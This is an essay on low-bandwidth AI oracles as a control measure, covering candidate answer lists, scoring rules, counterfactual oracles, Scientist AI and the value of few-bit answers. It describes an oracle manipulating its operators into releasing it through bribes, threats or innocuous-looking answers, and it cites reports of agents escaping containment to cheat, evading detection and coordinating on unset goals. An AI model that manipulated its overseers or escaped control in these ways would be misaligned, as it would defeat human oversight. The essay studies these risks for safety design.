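# Human Question-Asking as the Limit on What a Low-Bandwidth AI Oracle Can Do

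## Low-bandwidth oracles and what their users must supply

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended effect on the world is through its answers to questions. People read the answers and decide for themselves what to do. Researchers proposed the design for very capable future systems, reasoning that a machine confined to answering would be easier to control than one that acts. A low-bandwidth oracle is a stricter version that must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance, in the extreme case yes or no. Because it cannot offer anything the list lacks, its usefulness depends heavily on the people who write the list and decide what counts as a good pick.

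The reason to accept that drawback is that an oracle can act on the world through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models the problem as a single choice, in which the oracle picks whichever possible output brings it the most reward. Most outputs end the exchange, but at least one, labelled *e*, eventually leads someone to let the system out. The model assumes that escape brings the highest reward, so any sufficiently capable oracle picks *e*. The message might be a bribe, a threat, a show of benevolence, or an innocent-looking answer that leads to the system's release.

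Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately chose this worst case, since a design that holds against an arbitrarily clever oracle should also hold against a weaker one. It is hard to say how realistic the case is. They mention informal games in which the person playing the oracle talked their way out surprisingly often, but the supervisor was also played by a person, so no AI was involved. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the nonprofit LawZero, and his colleagues cite more direct evidence in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where they point to evaluations that found GPT-4, a model from 2023, at least as persuasive as people. Changing a reader's opinion is far short of persuading an operator to release a dangerous machine, but both require more words than a low-bandwidth oracle can output.

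### The list, the reward and the episode

Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the oracle's output to a candidate list *L* of permitted answers, which someone writes or generates before anyone consults the oracle. If an answer *e* would let the oracle escape but is not on the list, the oracle cannot choose it, however much reward escape would bring.

The length of the list also determines how much the oracle can express. Selection bits measure this as the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, log₂|*L*|. A yes-or-no oracle has 1 selection bit, a list of 8 options gives 3, and a list of 1,024 gives 10. The length of each option doesn't affect the count. If people write 1,024 research plans of fifty pages each, the oracle's pick still carries only 10 bits, because the oracle contributes only the choice of plan.

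People who want more general answers can build *L* a second way, by estimating *K*, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permitting every message shorter than that. This frees them from writing the answers only if *K* is large. Armstrong and O'Rourke use 5 bits as an example of a length someone might trust, and 5 bits allow 32 messages, about enough to pick one letter of the alphabet. Messages that short mean something only if people have agreed beforehand what each one stands for, which amounts to writing a list of candidate answers.

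Restricting each answer is not enough if the oracle can plan across many of them, because answers that are harmless individually might be harmful together. The design therefore rewards the oracle separately for each episode, which runs from a question to the delivery of the reward for its answer, and the oracle is meant to optimize only for the current episode. The scheme's safety depends on solving the separate problem of building a system that is indifferent to later episodes.

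The reward comes from a scoring rule: the procedure that decides, after the fact, how good the answer was and how much the oracle gets. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a point here that is easy to pass over. The list and the reward function together define the question. Suppose *L* names the companies on a stock exchange. The list alone does not tell anyone what the oracle is supposed to be choosing. Now add the reward

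R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where r(o) is the chosen company's rank by share performance at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1, the worst earns 0, and the rest fall evenly in between. The question has become which company's stock will do best this week. Reverse the ranking and the same list asks which stock to sell.

Small details of the rule can also change which company the oracle names. Suppose one of eight companies has a 60% chance of finishing first and a 40% chance of finishing last, while another is certain to finish third. The oracle earns 0.6 on average for naming the risky company and 5/7, or about 0.71, for naming the certain third. It therefore names the third-placed company, and users who thought they were asking for the most likely winner have misunderstood their own question.

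Armstrong and O'Rourke expect that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what its judges are after without anyone spelling out the rule. People could therefore use it for goals they can recognise but not define, provided the judges recognise them before the episode ends.

An oracle limited to a short list of answers can still change the outcome when people read its answer. If it names a share, for example, buyers may push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose answers do not depend on anyone knowing them, or questions they call "top answer preserving", where the option that would score best if the oracle stayed silent also scores best after it answers. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely option likely by naming it. A short list limits this effect because the oracle has fewer options to name. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued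 Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats the effect as part of the purpose of any oracle, because people consult one in order to be influenced by its answer, which then becomes one of the causes of the events it describes.

### The research-funding example

Stock price predictions are easy to score against the market, but Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider a case where it is much less obvious afterwards whether the oracle's answer was right. A funder has a list of research projects in machine learning, biotechnology, economics and other fields, and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. If the funder backed only the oracle's choice, there would be nothing to compare the result with, so Armstrong and O'Rourke propose also funding a second project drawn at random from the list. The funder later judges both projects, and can do so entirely subjectively. The oracle's reward depends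 on how much better its own choice did.

Armstrong returned to the example in *Contest*, a 2019 post inviting readers to propose good questions for oracles. In this version, the list has a million possible AI safety projects, so the oracle's choice carries about 20 selection bits, and the episode lasts a year. The oracle names team A, the funder picks team B at random, and the oracle gets its reward if the funder judges that A did better.

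The earlier version rewards the oracle by the margin of victory, while the later one rewards a win of any size equally. Suppose a long shot has a 10% chance of producing something worth 100 and otherwise produces nothing, a steady project always produces 5, and a typical rival produces 2. Under the earlier rule, the oracle expects a reward of 8 from the long shot and 3 from the steady project, so it names the long shot. Under the later rule, it has a 10% chance of a reward with the long shot and is nearly certain of one with the steady project, so it names the steady project. A funder who hopes for breakthroughs but adopts the later rule will therefore get a list of safe projects, even if the oracle is perfectly accurate.

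The example makes it possible to separate four things that people have to bring to a low-bandwidth oracle.

Users must supply a topic. Someone who asks an oracle which research projects to pursue has already picked that topic over everything else they could have asked about.

Users also need a list of candidate answers. Before they can ask the oracle to choose among a million projects, they need a description of each one. Someone also has to be confident that no item on the list would be dangerous to choose, which is much easier when the options are yes and no than when they are a million research proposals.

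The scoring rule includes the episode length as well as the formula. If an episode lasts one year, a project that would produce results in its tenth year looks like a failure, so the oracle has no reason to name it.

Finally, the user must be ready to act on the answer. A share has a market price whether or not anyone buys it, but an unfunded project produces no results to score. The funder has to pay for A and also for B, which is funded only to give A something to be measured against.

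This work is ordinary, and foundations already do most of it when they run a grant round. The oracle adds the choice from the short list. Armstrong similarly describes what people give up for safety: they can no longer ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion with the oracle to clarify what they meant. He and O'Rourke suggest splitting questions that are too big for one short list into small sub-questions that people can verify one at a time.

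Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, has no limit on answer length. It removes the incentive to manipulate readers by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the event in question, compares the answer with what happened and gives the reward. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the true value F. The best answer is then the expected value of F given that nobody sees the answer, which can differ from what happens when people do see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, where published predictions partly fulfilled themselves.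 For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a published prediction earned 7.8 once the oracle had predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the erased cases and stayed above zero for the published ones. The questions need even more care than a low-bandwidth oracle's, because a machine must be able to score the answers without human help. To ask whether a treatment works, people must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They also cannot consult a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, a restriction that *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also applies to its own version of the design.

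### Where the idea stands in 2026

The low-bandwidth oracle remains a proposal, while the AI systems in wide use today converse at length and act on their users' behalf, with no fixed list of answers. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on goals that nobody had set.

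LawZero is developing a related system, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The user supplies a context *x* and a statement *y*, and the system returns the probability of *y* given *x*. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and his colleagues liken the design to earlier work on oracles, including Armstrong's.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a scheming reward-maximiser and restrict what it can say. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead try to train a system that has no stake in the outcome. Their training data mark most text as a record that somebody made a claim, and the system must infer whether the claim is true. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. This would rule out the research-funding reward, which depends on what happens after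 people follow the advice. Under stated assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is reassuring only if dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the data equally well, which they argue but do not prove. The bound does not cover misuse or honest mistakes.

The system is also unfinished. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that the plan was still to build a rough first version. Wiblin reports that critics worry the approach will arrive too late to matter. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described a system under construction.

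Bengio said in the interview that he had presented such predictors as "safe oracles", and conceded that the world is demanding agents. He therefore has in mind that Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail that checks other systems' actions. This use requires people to write few questions, because the question hardly changes from one case to the next: how likely is this action to cause this kind of harm? The supervised agent supplies the action, and the guardrail blocks it if the probability of harm is above a set threshold. People have to decide once which harms to ask about and how much risk to accept.

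For open-ended research, Scientist AI has a component called the Explainer that proposes intermediate statements, much as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging a conjecture. The system can show those statements to the user, so it can convey more information than a low-bandwidth oracle. But the user still supplies the conjecture in the query. A funder who wanted advice on the million projects would have to describe them, write statements such as "project A will outperform project B within a year", and define "outperform". The statement would then contain the scoring rule, and the funder would still have to choose the topic, find the candidates and fund the winner.

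## The argument that posing the question is the scarce work

A funder who must choose the topic, describe the candidates and define success does much of the work before the oracle answers. People who doubt that low-bandwidth oracles would be useful generalise from cases like this. They argue that if answers are easy to get and good questions are rare, a machine that gives only short answers leaves the hard part to its users. The argument has five premises, and different evidence would refute each one.

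1. *Under a tight limit, the oracle only selects among what people offer.* For a single question, this follows from the definition. It would fail for a long series of questions if people could use the answers to spell out something that nobody had thought of, one letter at a time.
2. *The question and the list therefore cap the value of the answer.* At best, the oracle points to the best option that people have listed. A counterexample would be an answer that proved very valuable even though the question was a poor one.
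3. *Unaided people frame both badly where they understand least, which is where help is worth most.* A good record of questions that people posed long before they could answer them would count against this. So would evidence that the most valuable help concerns things people already understand well enough to ask about.
4. *Splitting the problem into small questions does not remove the need.* Someone still has to know where to split it. A routine that produced each question from the previous answers, with no insight from the user, would refute this.
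5. *Help from the oracle itself widens the channel.* An oracle that writes questions has far more possible outputs than one that picks from a short list. The premise would fail if an oracle could give useful help through a choice small enough to be safe.

Most of the disagreement is about people: how badly they ask, and whether any safe kind of help would let them ask better.

### The provability oracle

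Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, put much of the argument into a dialogue. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice tightens the design in response. She seals the machine in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth, then limits its answers to a few bits and fixes when each one arrives, so that it cannot signal through delays. She proposes to ask it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that a hostile system could use even that answer to steer people towards building another hostile system.

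Alice's last design uses an answer that people can check without trusting the oracle. They choose a theorem in advance. The oracle tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics, and passes its attempt to a separate program called a verifier. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, and thermite then destroys it without anyone having read the proof.

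This leaves the oracle with one selection bit, which it can misuse in only one direction. It cannot get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof, but it can get a 0 for a provable theorem by submitting nonsense. A 0 therefore shows only that the oracle did not supply a proof.

Bob agrees that this system might be safe but objects that it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says researchers at MIRI rarely know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true, because they spend most of their effort thinking up theorems and little proving them. He adds that if they had owned Alice's box from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by only a week or perhaps a month.

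Those figures are one insider's impression of one small institute, and they also give a reason to doubt that good questions are scarce. A field that would be decades ahead must have had plenty of them waiting for answers. Bob can still call the box useless because he judges it by whether it would save the world, a test that most things people would gladly pay for fail. When Alice then suggests letting the oracle propose theorems itself, Bob answers that this would restore the rich output channel she had just removed.

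### A million Einsteins and a genie

Good questions would be scarce even if the oracle could give long answers. In *Asking Precise Questions*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a box as smart as a million Einsteins who cooperate for a century on every question. Its answers can be long, but it solves only precisely specified problems. The user writes a program that scores any proposed answer, and the box looks for the answer with the highest score. The user can ask for the values of ten parameters that best explain an experiment's data, but not for an analysis of the result. Similarly, they can ask for a program that beats a particular Go program despite a nine-stone handicap, but not for one that plays Go well.

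Christiano doubts that humanity would get any earth-shattering insight from a single question to the box, though he allows that this may be a failure of his own creativity. A commenter points out that a user can combine a million questions into one by adding up the scores of separate problems. The user can't follow up on the answers, however.

Another commenter is more hopeful about repeated use and suggests using the box for protein folding and plasma control. The reply is that people cannot yet describe many physical systems well enough to turn the main problems of synthetic biology or nanotechnology into precise questions. On this view, the box would speed up nearly every field by solving subproblems but would solve few problems outright. This conclusion is milder than Bob's, and it concerns a machine with no limit on the length of its answers. If it is right, letting a low-bandwidth oracle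 give longer answers would not remove its users' difficulty in posing precise questions.

An earlier version of this argument appears in a science fiction story that one commenter in the same discussion half remembers and another identifies as Robert Sheckley's "Ask a Foolish Question". A space traveller finds a fabled oracle that will answer anything, but learns nothing useful except that whoever knows precisely what to ask is already most of the way to the answer. A third commenter suspects this is false and expects a tipping point after which answers to precise questions make more and more questions precise.

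In *The NP genie*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets a related puzzle that makes asking look much easier. The genie answers only by pointing to ordinary evidence that any competent person can check without trusting the genie. It is named after NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find. Each answer may have up to 1,000 characters. After about 20 seconds' thought, Aaronson had six questions, including where to find the missing Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, where to point a radio telescope to find extraterrestrial life, and how to settle P versus NP, the central open problem of computer science.

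Most of these questions are about where to find something that people can already describe, which may explain why they took 20 seconds. Policy questions are harder to adapt to the genie. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objects in the comments that a climate plan that people expect to work may differ from one that does work. Aaronson later asked everyone proposing a question to explain, if it wasn't obvious, how they would verify the answer. That requirement resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's scoring rule, and meeting it is often the hardest part of writing the question.

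Aaronson also notes that hints of "hotter" or "colder" would serve about as well as written answers, because people could find the evidence by repeatedly halving the possibilities. A message of 1,000 characters at 7 bits each would take 7,000 yes-or-no answers. An oracle could therefore convey something that nobody had listed, but only by sending the kind of long message that a tight limit is meant to prevent.

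### What one bit about the Riemann hypothesis would have been worth

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. Readers can now compare Alice's one-bit answer with a full proof.

The hypothesis concerns how regularly the primes are spread. Treating each number *x* as prime with probability 1/ln(*x*) gives a good estimate of the number of primes up to *n*. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is never wrong by much more than √*n*. When *n* is one trillion, √*n* is one million, while the number of primes is about 38 billion.

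Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes his remark that the statement was "very probable". Riemann made a few brief attempts at a proof, then set them aside because he did not need one for the work he was doing. Sheckley's moral fits this history badly, because people knew precisely what to ask 167 years before they had the answer. The history is also evidence against the premise that people ask badly about what they do not understand, but only weak evidence, because Riemann understood the subject better than almost anyone alive and the bad questions people asked in 1859 have been forgotten.

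Most experts would have learned little from a bare "yes, it is provable." In the comments under *The NP genie*, Aaronson declined to use a question on the hypothesis because he was already convinced it was true. A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. For someone who is 99% sure of a yes, it carries about 0.08 bits on average. A true statement can lack a proof, so Alice's verifier would also have settled whether the hypothesis was provable. It would also have confirmed the many results that mathematicians had derived by assuming the hypothesis. But AI had proved a weaker version before November, and according to Aaronson that version had most of the consequences for number theory.

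Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A written version ran to more than 250,000 unreadable pages, so Alpöge released only the code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly this statement, and that the proof is valid. Two of these four checks concern the question. Experts had written the hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before there was any proof to compare it with. Without their work, a valid proof could have proved something else.

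Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, but Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. A participant in the discussion of *Asking Precise Questions* had already imagined inscrutable 100-page formal proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, and remarked that people want to advance mathematics more than they want proofs of hard theorems.

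For about the first day, then, mathematicians had little more than a trustworthy 1 for the Riemann hypothesis. They also had a second 1, because the code proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which yields similar estimates for primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. An oracle asked only about the Riemann hypothesis could not have given them this second answer.

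### What mathematicians have learned from the proof

Nobody destroyed the proof, so people could start to analyze it. According to Alpöge, it descends from Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogous statement about function fields, which are built from polynomials. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, the number of times an expression vanishes at the same point. Mathematicians normally detect multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating differentiation with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links.

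Readers have also worked out the overall route, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes in three stages. First, the chains of theta lifts give an upper bound on certain sums over primes. Second, a zero of Riemann's function to the right of the line where the hypothesis places it would make the sums exceed that bound, so there are no such zeros. Third, a symmetry of the function excludes zeros on the left. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving the upper bound.

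That is still a long way from understanding the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. He put the Riemann proof last, behind two results about fluids that came with papers people could read. Tao took some comfort from having a human author to consult, but Alpöge admits releasing the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The fullest guide so far is Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright.

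On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same five theorems. Everyone already knew the theorems were provable, so the short version is valuable because people have a better chance of following it. But brevity alone does not make a proof readable, and an edition that Sernau's team laid out for readers is longer, at 300,000 lines.

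A single bit can also hide differences between answers. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, a 1970s conjecture that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute a matrix's permanent, a quantity defined much like its determinant. A one-bit oracle would have answered yes in both cases. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the circuit's size must grow at least as fast as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) for an *n*-by-*n* matrix, while OpenAI's gives the weaker bound exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)).

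### What the test does to the argument

The Riemann case supports the claim that a one-bit oracle would be of little use to mathematicians, but for a different reason than the argument gives. The question was excellent, since it was precise, famous and already written in a form that a computer could check. The answer would have been worth little because one bit cannot convey an idea, and improving the question "is it provable?" would not have changed that.

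A defender of the argument could reply that mathematicians had asked for the wrong thing. They wanted new methods, and a proof of the hypothesis was a stand-in for them. Tao describes another problem of this kind, the long-standing question of whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Tao (2026) explained in September that the answer would hardly affect weather forecasting, since engineers already know from experience how far they can rely on the equations. The problem mattered as a source of new mathematics, and Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. The reply has some force, but "find a proof that will teach us something" is not a question with a short list of possible answers.

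People also asked many questions between 1859 and the proof. Alpöge chose a simplified setting, combined two ideas that worked there and steered Claude towards the right full-scale version, before Claude "far outpaced" its human partner near the end. Other results needed much less guidance. OpenAI released more than 370 in October, and Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035*, a newsletter on AI in science, that most came from a single prompt each. For those problems, people had to supply little more than the stated conjecture.

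Such results use up the questions mathematicians already have. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether the discipline is about to be "solved", as many people think chess has been. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked for years towards one of the theorems in OpenAI's October release. In a message reproduced in *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz pictured a future that would be heavenly for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, which AI could help to check and carry out. Thinking up theorems would then be most of the work, as Bob said it already was at MIRI.

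In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky treats the proof as a warning sign, for reasons unrelated to the theorem's uses. He argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. This is roughly the set of questions Christiano's box could answer, and Yudkowsky evidently thinks it is large enough to be dangerous.

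A few bits can also be very useful when people have already done the writing. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who was attempting the same theorem without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, as Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. A low-bandwidth oracle could do a version of this job by identifying the page that contains the first serious error. The candidate list would be the page numbers, so the answer would take just under 10 selection bits. An expert could then check that page. Anyone could have written the question and the list in a minute, but only because Masullo had already written the draft.

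## What a few-bit answer is worth

The value of a few-bit answer depends on what people do after hearing it. Ten bits could have saved Masullo's readers a long search, while one bit about the Riemann hypothesis would have changed little for most mathematicians.

Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, worked out how to measure this in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. Suppose someone must choose an action *x* whose utility U(*x*) is uncertain, and an oracle will give answer *a* with probability P(*a*). The value of asking is

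V = Σ P(*a*) · max E[U(*x*) | *a*] − max E[U(*x*)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers and each maximum runs over the available actions. The first term is the average result if the user hears the answer and then acts as well as possible. The second is the result of the best action without it.

*The Value of Information in War*, which credits Howard with inventing the theory, gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy an umbrella when there is a 10% chance of heavy rain. Rain would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella costs $50 on average. Suppose an umbrella costs $20. Without a forecast, the person should buy one. With a perfect forecast, the person buys one only when rain is coming, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. If an umbrella costs $60, it is better to risk the suit when there is no forecast, and a perfect forecast is worth $44.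 If umbrellas are free, or cost more than the suit, the forecast is worth nothing.

The forecast is worth nothing in those cases because the person would do the same thing whatever it was. When one action is best after every possible answer, the two terms of the formula are equal and V is zero. The effort of finding the answer does not affect V, so even a result that took a century to prove is worth nothing to a user who would act the same way regardless. The formula leaves out the pleasure of knowing, which may be considerable for a mathematician. V is also an average over the possible answers, taken before the answer arrives. Someone who was going to leave the umbrella in the shop learns nothing useful from a forecast of sunshine, but asking was still worthwhile because the forecast might have been rain.

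An answer chosen from *n* options can lead to at most *n* different actions. A yes-or-no oracle can therefore only help its users choose between two plans, and its value depends on how good those plans are and how much they differ.

### Picking the best of *n* proposals

The value of an answer is easy to calculate for the research-funding question that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe. Suppose a funder has *n* proposals and a perfect oracle that names the best one. The proposals' true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The funder cannot tell the proposals apart, so a choice made without the oracle is worth *m* on average.

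The best of *n* proposals is worth less than *x* only if all *n* of them are, which has probability F(*x*)ⁿ if each one falls below *x* with probability F(*x*). *Sampling with Costs* (2015) uses this fact to calculate the gain from choosing among items whose values the chooser can assess perfectly. For a normal distribution, the expected value of the best proposal is

*m* + *s* · e(*n*),

where e(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. There is no simple formula for e(*n*) in general, but people have needed it for many purposes. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) applies it to researchers who train a neural network several times and report the best run, and gives 1.163 for 5 runs and 1.539 for 10. *Optimizing for Rotisserie Fantasy Basketball* (2025) takes its values from tables that Teichroew published in 1956,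 which stop at 20.

The table below extends the calculation to a million proposals. The last column uses a different distribution, which the next part of this section describes.

| Proposals | Selection bits | Normal: gain over the average, in spreads | Pareto: best proposal as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.42 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 3.24 | 28 |
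| 1,000,000 | about 20 | 4.86 | 886 |

If the average proposal is worth 100 and the spread is 20, a perfect oracle's choice is worth about 111 from a list of two, 128 from eight, 165 from a thousand and 197 from a million. The first bit adds 0.56 spreads, the twentieth adds only about 0.14, and all twenty together add less than five.

Better proposals can help as much as a longer list. A funder with a thousand proposals could match the result from a million by raising their average value by 1.62 spreads, or by increasing the spread by half. Raising the average improves the final result but not the oracle's contribution, which is *s* · e(*n*). The oracle therefore adds little when the proposals are nearly equal, even if they are all excellent.

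Two of the assumptions make the oracle seem more valuable than it is. The first is that the funder has no judgment. If the funder's own estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, picking the proposal with the highest estimate gains half as much as a perfect choice, or 1.62 spreads from a list of a thousand. The oracle then adds only the other half.

The second assumption is that the proposals are independent. People who have read the same papers tend to propose similar projects, which succeed or fail together. If every pair of proposals has a correlation of *r*, the gain shrinks to *s* · √(1 − *r*) · e(*n*). With a correlation of 0.75, a million proposals give a gain of 2.43 spreads, slightly less than a hundred independent ones would. The list also leaves out any idea that nobody would have written down, however long it gets.

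In the normal case, the arithmetic supports the view that users limit what a low-bandwidth oracle can do. The oracle's contribution is proportional to the spread of the users' own ideas, and lengthening their list of ideas adds little.

### When the best ideas are worth far more than the rest

The result changes if a few proposals are worth far more than the others. Suppose the values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, so that every proposal is worth at least 1 and the chance that it is worth more than *x* is 1/*x*². The average proposal is worth 2, but the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Its standard deviation is infinite, so the oracle's gain can't be measured in standard deviations.

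The expected value of the best of *n* proposals is now close to √(π*n*), so making the list four times as long doubles it. It is about 56 for a thousand proposals and about 1,772 for a million, which is 886 times the value of an average proposal. Rare, very large successes raise that last figure, but the median value of the best of a million is still about 1,200.

The people who write such a list need no unusual insight. They could all be drawing ordinary ideas from the same distribution, provided they write enough of them and the oracle can recognise the exceptional one. The question and the list still limit how valuable the answer can be, but that limit may be very high.

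The difference also affects how many proposals are worth writing. If each proposal costs a thousandth of a spread to write, a funder facing the normal distribution should stop at about 300. A funder facing the Pareto distribution should continue to nearly 200,000 if each costs a thousandth of the average proposal's value.

Heavy tails also make the scoring rule more important. Armstrong's 2019 rule rewards every win equally. The hundredth-best project in a list of a million beats a random rival 99.99% of the time, so the oracle loses almost no reward by naming it instead of the best. But under the Pareto distribution, the hundredth-best project is worth about 100, while the best is worth 1,772. A small error in judging the contest could lead the oracle to name the wrong project. Rewarding the oracle by its margin of victory gives it a strong reason to find the best one.

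The values of the options tend towards a bell curve when many small, independent influences add up, as they do for the yields of similar crop varieties or the travel times of alternative delivery routes. Heavy tails are more likely when influences multiply or success leads to more success, as with start-up investments, book sales and citations to scientific papers. In other problems, the values have a ceiling. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Sampling with Costs* gives the expected best of *n* options as *n*/(*n* + 1), so 8 options already give 0.89 and a longer list can add at most 0.11. Choosing a supplier for a standard part is probably close to this case.

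In research funding, proposals to refine an established manufacturing process probably have a thin tail, while a list of speculative research programmes probably has a heavy one. It is hard for a funder to check which kind of tail a list has, because the results of fifty projects give very little evidence about whether the best in a million would be five spreads above the average or hundreds of times better than it. The case for writing a very long list depends on that part of the distribution.

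### Even splits and useful questions

So far the oracle has chosen directly from a list. If it can answer only yes or no, the user also has to decide how to divide up the possibilities.

Suppose the first serious error in Masullo's 940-page draft is equally likely to be on any page. Asking "is it on page 1?" would usually rule out only one page, while asking "is it in the first 470 pages?" rules out half of them whatever the answer. A reader who keeps halving the remaining pages can find the right one in at most ten questions, while checking pages one by one would take about 470 questions on average.

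In general, a yes that had probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so an unlikely answer is more informative when it comes. The average over both answers is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is greatest, at exactly 1 bit, when *p* is one half. A yes to the question about page 1 would carry almost 10 bits, but it comes so rarely that the question carries only about 0.012 bits on average. The split should be even in probability, which need not mean an equal number of pages. If a reader already thinks there is a 50% chance that the error is on page 400, the best question is about page 400 alone.

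However, an answer that carries more information can be worth less. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, learning whether it will rain could be worth $44, even though the answer yields only 0.47 bits when the chance of rain is 10%. Learning whether a fair coin will land heads yields a full bit but is useless for that decision.

Of two questions relevant to a decision, the one whose answer carries more information can be less useful. Imagine seven research projects, exactly one of which will succeed. Project A has a 30% chance of being the one, B has 20%, and the other five have 10% each. The funder can back only one and, without asking anything, would choose A. If the funder first asks "is it A or B?", yes and no are equally likely, so the answer carries a full bit. The funder then backs A after a yes and one of the other five after a no, for a 40% chance of success overall.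 The answer to "is it A?" carries only 0.88 bits, but it lets the funder back A after a yes and B after a no, for a 50% chance of success.

With two questions to ask, the ranking reverses. Starting with "is it A or B?" now gives a 70% chance of success, while starting with "is it A?" gives 60%, because after a yes there is nothing left to learn. The funder could do well with either one or two questions by first asking whether the winner is A or one of two particular 10% projects. This is also an even split, so it carries exactly as many bits as "is it A or B?", which did worst when there was only one question to ask. Counting bits is a good guide early in a long series of questions, but near the end the user needs to think about which answers would change the decision.

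### One engine move in a game of chess

Chess is a good practical example of the value of a few bits. Chess programs, called engines, are much stronger than any person. Heavy use of an engine is easier to detect, so cheats have a reason to use one sparingly.

Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* reports former world champion Viswanathan Anand's estimate that one bit per game, a yes-or-no answer about whether a sacrifice is sound, could be worth 150 rating points. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master who develops statistical tests for cheating, called the estimate reliable and said his regular methods would almost never catch a single assisted move.

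The difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* gives the usual logistic formula, under which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75%. A 150-point advantage gives about 70%, so Anand's bit would turn an even match into a fairly one-sided one.

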